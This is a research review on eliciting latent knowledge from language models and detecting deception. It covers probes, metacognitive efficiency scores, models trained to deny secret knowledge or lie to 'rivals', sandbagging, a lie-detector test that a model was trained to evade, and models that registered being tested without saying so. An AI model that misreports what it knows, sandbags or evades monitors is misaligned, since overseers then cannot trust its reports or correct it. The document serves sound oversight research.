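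Suppose the developers assume the sun was shining on every warm, dry day, and suppose they were right about all the training reports. After training, the system receives a report from a warm, dry day when smoke hid the sun, and it can infer the smoke from the pattern of measurements. An honest system would answer that the sun was not shining, but one that learned to match the developers' answers would say it was.

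The theorem assumes that, as far as the developers know, the training strategy could produce any system that performs optimally in training. Real training may favor some of these systems over others, for example because they are simpler, and this might make honesty more likely. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the developers represent the world with the same variables. This removes the translation problem in the SmartVault, where the network and its owner represent the diamond's location differently.

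### Whether reading activations avoids the theorem

The theorem covers training that depends only on behavior, and Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on activations to future work. Whether the theorem's conclusion extends to such feedback seems to depend on how researchers decide what a pattern in the activations means.

Training a probe on labeled answers recreates much of the problem. The probe also answers questions, using activations as its input, and its training rewards it only for matching the labels. If the activations contain both the true answer and the answer a person would believe, and the two agree on every training question, a probe for either one will fit the labels equally well. The probe is not an agent in the everyday sense, but Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents.

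Limiting the probe's power could favor the true answer. A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would conclude from a video, so it can report that conclusion only if the network has already computed it. A network trained only to predict camera images might not compute it. But a language model is trained to predict text that people wrote, which often requires estimating what the writer believes. A linear probe could then read either that estimate or the true answer.

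A method could avoid the theorem if it gave researchers some other reason to identify a pattern with the truth. For example, they might trace how the network uses the pattern to make predictions. They could then reward reports that match the pattern, which would favor honesty over imitation, but only if they had identified the right pattern.

### What an efficiency score adds and what it misses

On questions with known answers, AUROC2, the M-ratio and the information measures help quantify how much of what a model internally registers is lost in its reports. Researchers can use them to compare prompts and training methods, and to reject a method whose reports are uninformative even on checkable questions. But these measures need correctness labels, so researchers can't calculate them for the questions that make ELK hard. They also can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator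 if both give the same answers and confidence ratings on the checkable questions.

The scores also average over questions, which can hide selective misreporting. Suppose one model does a two-choice task with a d′ of 2 and no bias, and gives the same high and low ratings as the ideal observer described earlier. A second model matches the first on 95% of questions but reverses its ratings on the other 5%, chosen at random. A third reverses its ratings only on questions about one subject, which also make up 5% of the test and are as difficult as the rest. A fourth is the sentence-sorting model described earlier, with a meta-d′ of 1.

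| Model | Correct answers rated high | Wrong answers rated high | AUROC2 | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful on every question | 59.4% | 14.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Reverses a random 5% of ratings | 58.5% | 17.9% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Reverses every rating on one subject | 58.5% | 17.9% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Loses information on all subjects | 44.6% | 21.7% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The second and third models get the same scores, although one makes scattered errors and the other misreports everything it registers about a subject. An M-ratio of 0.88 is also higher than all but one of those Servajean and Servajean measured. The fourth model scores much lower, even though it may conceal nothing and just produce its ratings noisily.

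Scoring the third model's special subject separately would expose the problem. Its AUROC2 there is 0.27, so low confidence is a sign that an answer is right. But a researcher would need to know which questions to group together and what the correct answers are. If the model misreports only on questions whose answers nobody can check, the test won't include any of them, and the M-ratio will be 1.

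The M-ratio can also miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Suppose a model adds noise to its evidence, then uses the noisy version both to answer and to rate its confidence. Its d′ and meta-d′ fall together, so the ratio stays at 1.

### Lossy reports and deliberate misreports

A report can lose information for ordinary reasons, such as a habit of writing only a few round numbers. By contrast, a model misreports deliberately, in the sense used here, if it uses a piece of information in its other behavior but gives a false report about it under particular conditions, such as when someone asks directly. This definition does not require conscious intentions.

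Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it when asked. In one case, the model's replies were consistent with knowing that the user was female, but the model denied knowing this. The researchers then tested whether various techniques could help another language model guess the secret. In the most effective techniques, they wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model with the secret continue it. This requires no access to activations, so a model's text can still reveal knowledge that it denies having.

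This kind of model may help tell the two explanations apart. A model that can describe a user's age and occupation but denies knowing the user's gender, while relying on it elsewhere, probably doesn't have general trouble putting information into words. But this test requires an investigator to suspect the right fact and find behavior that depends on it. Cywiński and colleagues knew what they had taught the models, so they could check guesses about it.

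### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to extend a readout to untrustworthy answers. The researchers trained models to answer correctly if the name Alice was in the prompt and to make systematic errors if the name was Bob. For example, a model should label 45 + 32 = 77 true when the prompt names Alice and false when it names Bob. With Bob, it should label 45 + 32 = 87 true instead, because Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. The researchers trained eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 quirky models.

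They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using prompts with Bob. This imitates a situation where people can check easy answers but have to rely on a probe for hard ones, when the model's own answers may be false. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

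share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor came from probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from probes trained on the correct answers in prompts with Alice. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The share recovered varied widely between tasks, with 92% for judging the tone of reviews and 40% for science questions.

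In the middle layers, probes usually continued to track the correct answer when the name changed to Bob, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. This rule uses only the trusted questions, so researchers could apply it without labels for the untrustworthy ones.

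They also built a detector that compared the probes' outputs across layers with the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Bob's name alone might have been enough to identify his prompts, but the detector did worse on tasks where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests it responded at least partly to the change in how the models answered.

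The experiment leaves the main difficulty in ELK largely untested. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either the correct answer or what the model will output, and the experiment distinguishes these two possibilities. But it includes no human evaluator whose beliefs match the truth on the easy questions and differ from it on the hard ones. Bob's rule can't substitute for one, because it often gives the wrong answer on Alice's easy questions too, so a probe that followed it would often contradict the training labels.

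### The true answer or the prescribed answer

A probe can fail this kind of transfer even when the truth is easy to read from the activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit. The model should tell the bit to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

| Secret bit | Questioner | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
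| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who trains a probe only on conversations with allies can't tell which of the last two columns it has learned, because they are identical there. With rivals the columns are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true answer has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. As in the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, two targets agree throughout training and conflict afterwards.

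A probe could also predict the answer by learning which letter the model was about to write. To prevent this, Jayabahu had the model answer with one of two letters and changed what they stood for in every conversation. A model might have to write K for 1 in one conversation and L for 1 in the next.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for answering allies truthfully and rivals falsely, until it gave every tested rival a false answer. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded from them. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including conversations where the truth and the model's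 answer differed.

An AUROC of 0.006 becomes almost perfect if the researcher reverses the scores, but the researcher would have to know when to reverse them, and not every probe trained on allies failed this way. In a different experiment, Jayabahu tested two probes on a Llama model prompted to deceive rivals. Both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but their AUROCs for the true bit with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. A researcher could not have told which probe to use by testing them on trusted examples. Training on both kinds of conversation solves the problem in the game, but it requires labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have before catching the model.

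In the models where the final-layer probes failed, probes trained on allies often worked at earlier layers, as in the study by Mallen and colleagues. However, the prompt stated the bit, so an early layer might contain only a copy of it. When Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation performed at chance through layer 16 and almost perfectly in later layers. In a repeat of this experiment, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer tested, so choosing an earlier layer would not have helped. But that model was a less reliable subject, because it gave allies the right answer only 73% of the time.

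### A concealed-information test for models

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapts a method in which investigators present a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto does this with multiple-choice questions, using the model's activations at the last token of each option.

To find a direction that indicates recognition, the method uses questions that the model answers correctly when nothing encourages it to conceal the answer. For each question, it subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from those for the correct option, then averages these differences over the questions to get a direction w. On a new question, each option j with activations x_j gets the score:

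r_j = w · x_j

The option with the highest score is the one the model seems to recognize. When prompts told eight models to give false answers, this method identified the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers the models did not know, accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Another model answers well only when the prompt contains a password. The method had an accuracy of 0.93 in identifying the answers this model withheld.

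In the training questions, the correct option is also the one the model is about to choose, which creates the same ambiguity as Jayabahu's conversations with allies. Dingeto tested for this by fitting the direction on honest answers and applying it to concealed ones. A simple two-option probe fell to chance, but the recognition direction still identified the correct answer. The signal in Gemma-2-9B was strongest in the middle layers and almost disappeared near the output, which may explain why the direction passed a test that many of Jayabahu's final-layer probes failed.

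Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it needs no separate honest model and no outside collection of labeled statements. It still needs some questions with known answers, although ten were enough for an accuracy of 0.82 on Gemma. It also needs a set of candidate answers, which Dingeto built from the model's own samples for trivia questions without options.

On the questions that Dingeto used, the true option is normally also the one an informed person would choose. The results show that the direction can separate this option from the model's false output, but the direction may be tracking the accepted answer rather than the truth. The results therefore don't show which option it would identify as true if the model had worked out that the experts were wrong.

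To detect concealment without an answer key, Dingeto compares the score of the most recognized option with that of the option the model chose. The direction used to compute these scores comes from an earlier version of the same model, so the auditor needs access to that version. For the password-locked model, this comparison separated concealed answers from answers the model didn't know with an AUROC of 0.89. Signals from the model's outputs alone reached 0.85, and combining the two reached 0.93.

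A low recognition score is harder to interpret than a high one. Training to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma lowered its recognition score on the relevant questions from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. Dingeto takes this as evidence that the knowledge was gone, while acknowledging that further training can recover some of what such methods remove. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, find that most of the removal methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

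In another of Dingeto's own experiments, training rewarded a model for keeping the recognition signal low while withholding answers. Recognition in the readout fell to the level for unknown questions, even though the model could still answer when given a trigger. The test is therefore unreliable for a model that has learned to evade it.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that could reveal things researchers didn't think to look for. The method uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards them together for accurate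 reconstruction.

This training needs no answer key and no person to judge the descriptions, so it doesn't rely on the evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. If the first model always wrote "safe" for "dangerous" and the second always reversed the substitution, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a human reader would be misled. Starting from ordinary language models makes such a code less likely, but the reward does not rule it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly encourage faithful descriptions.

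The researchers therefore checked the descriptions with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its text. In another test, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to be misaligned, and agents that could read the descriptions did better than the baselines. These results suggest that the descriptions are useful for generating leads that investigators can check independently.

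Such tools are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at reasoning this way, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading a model's text. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. According to Lindsey, the increase in unwritten reasoning also makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.
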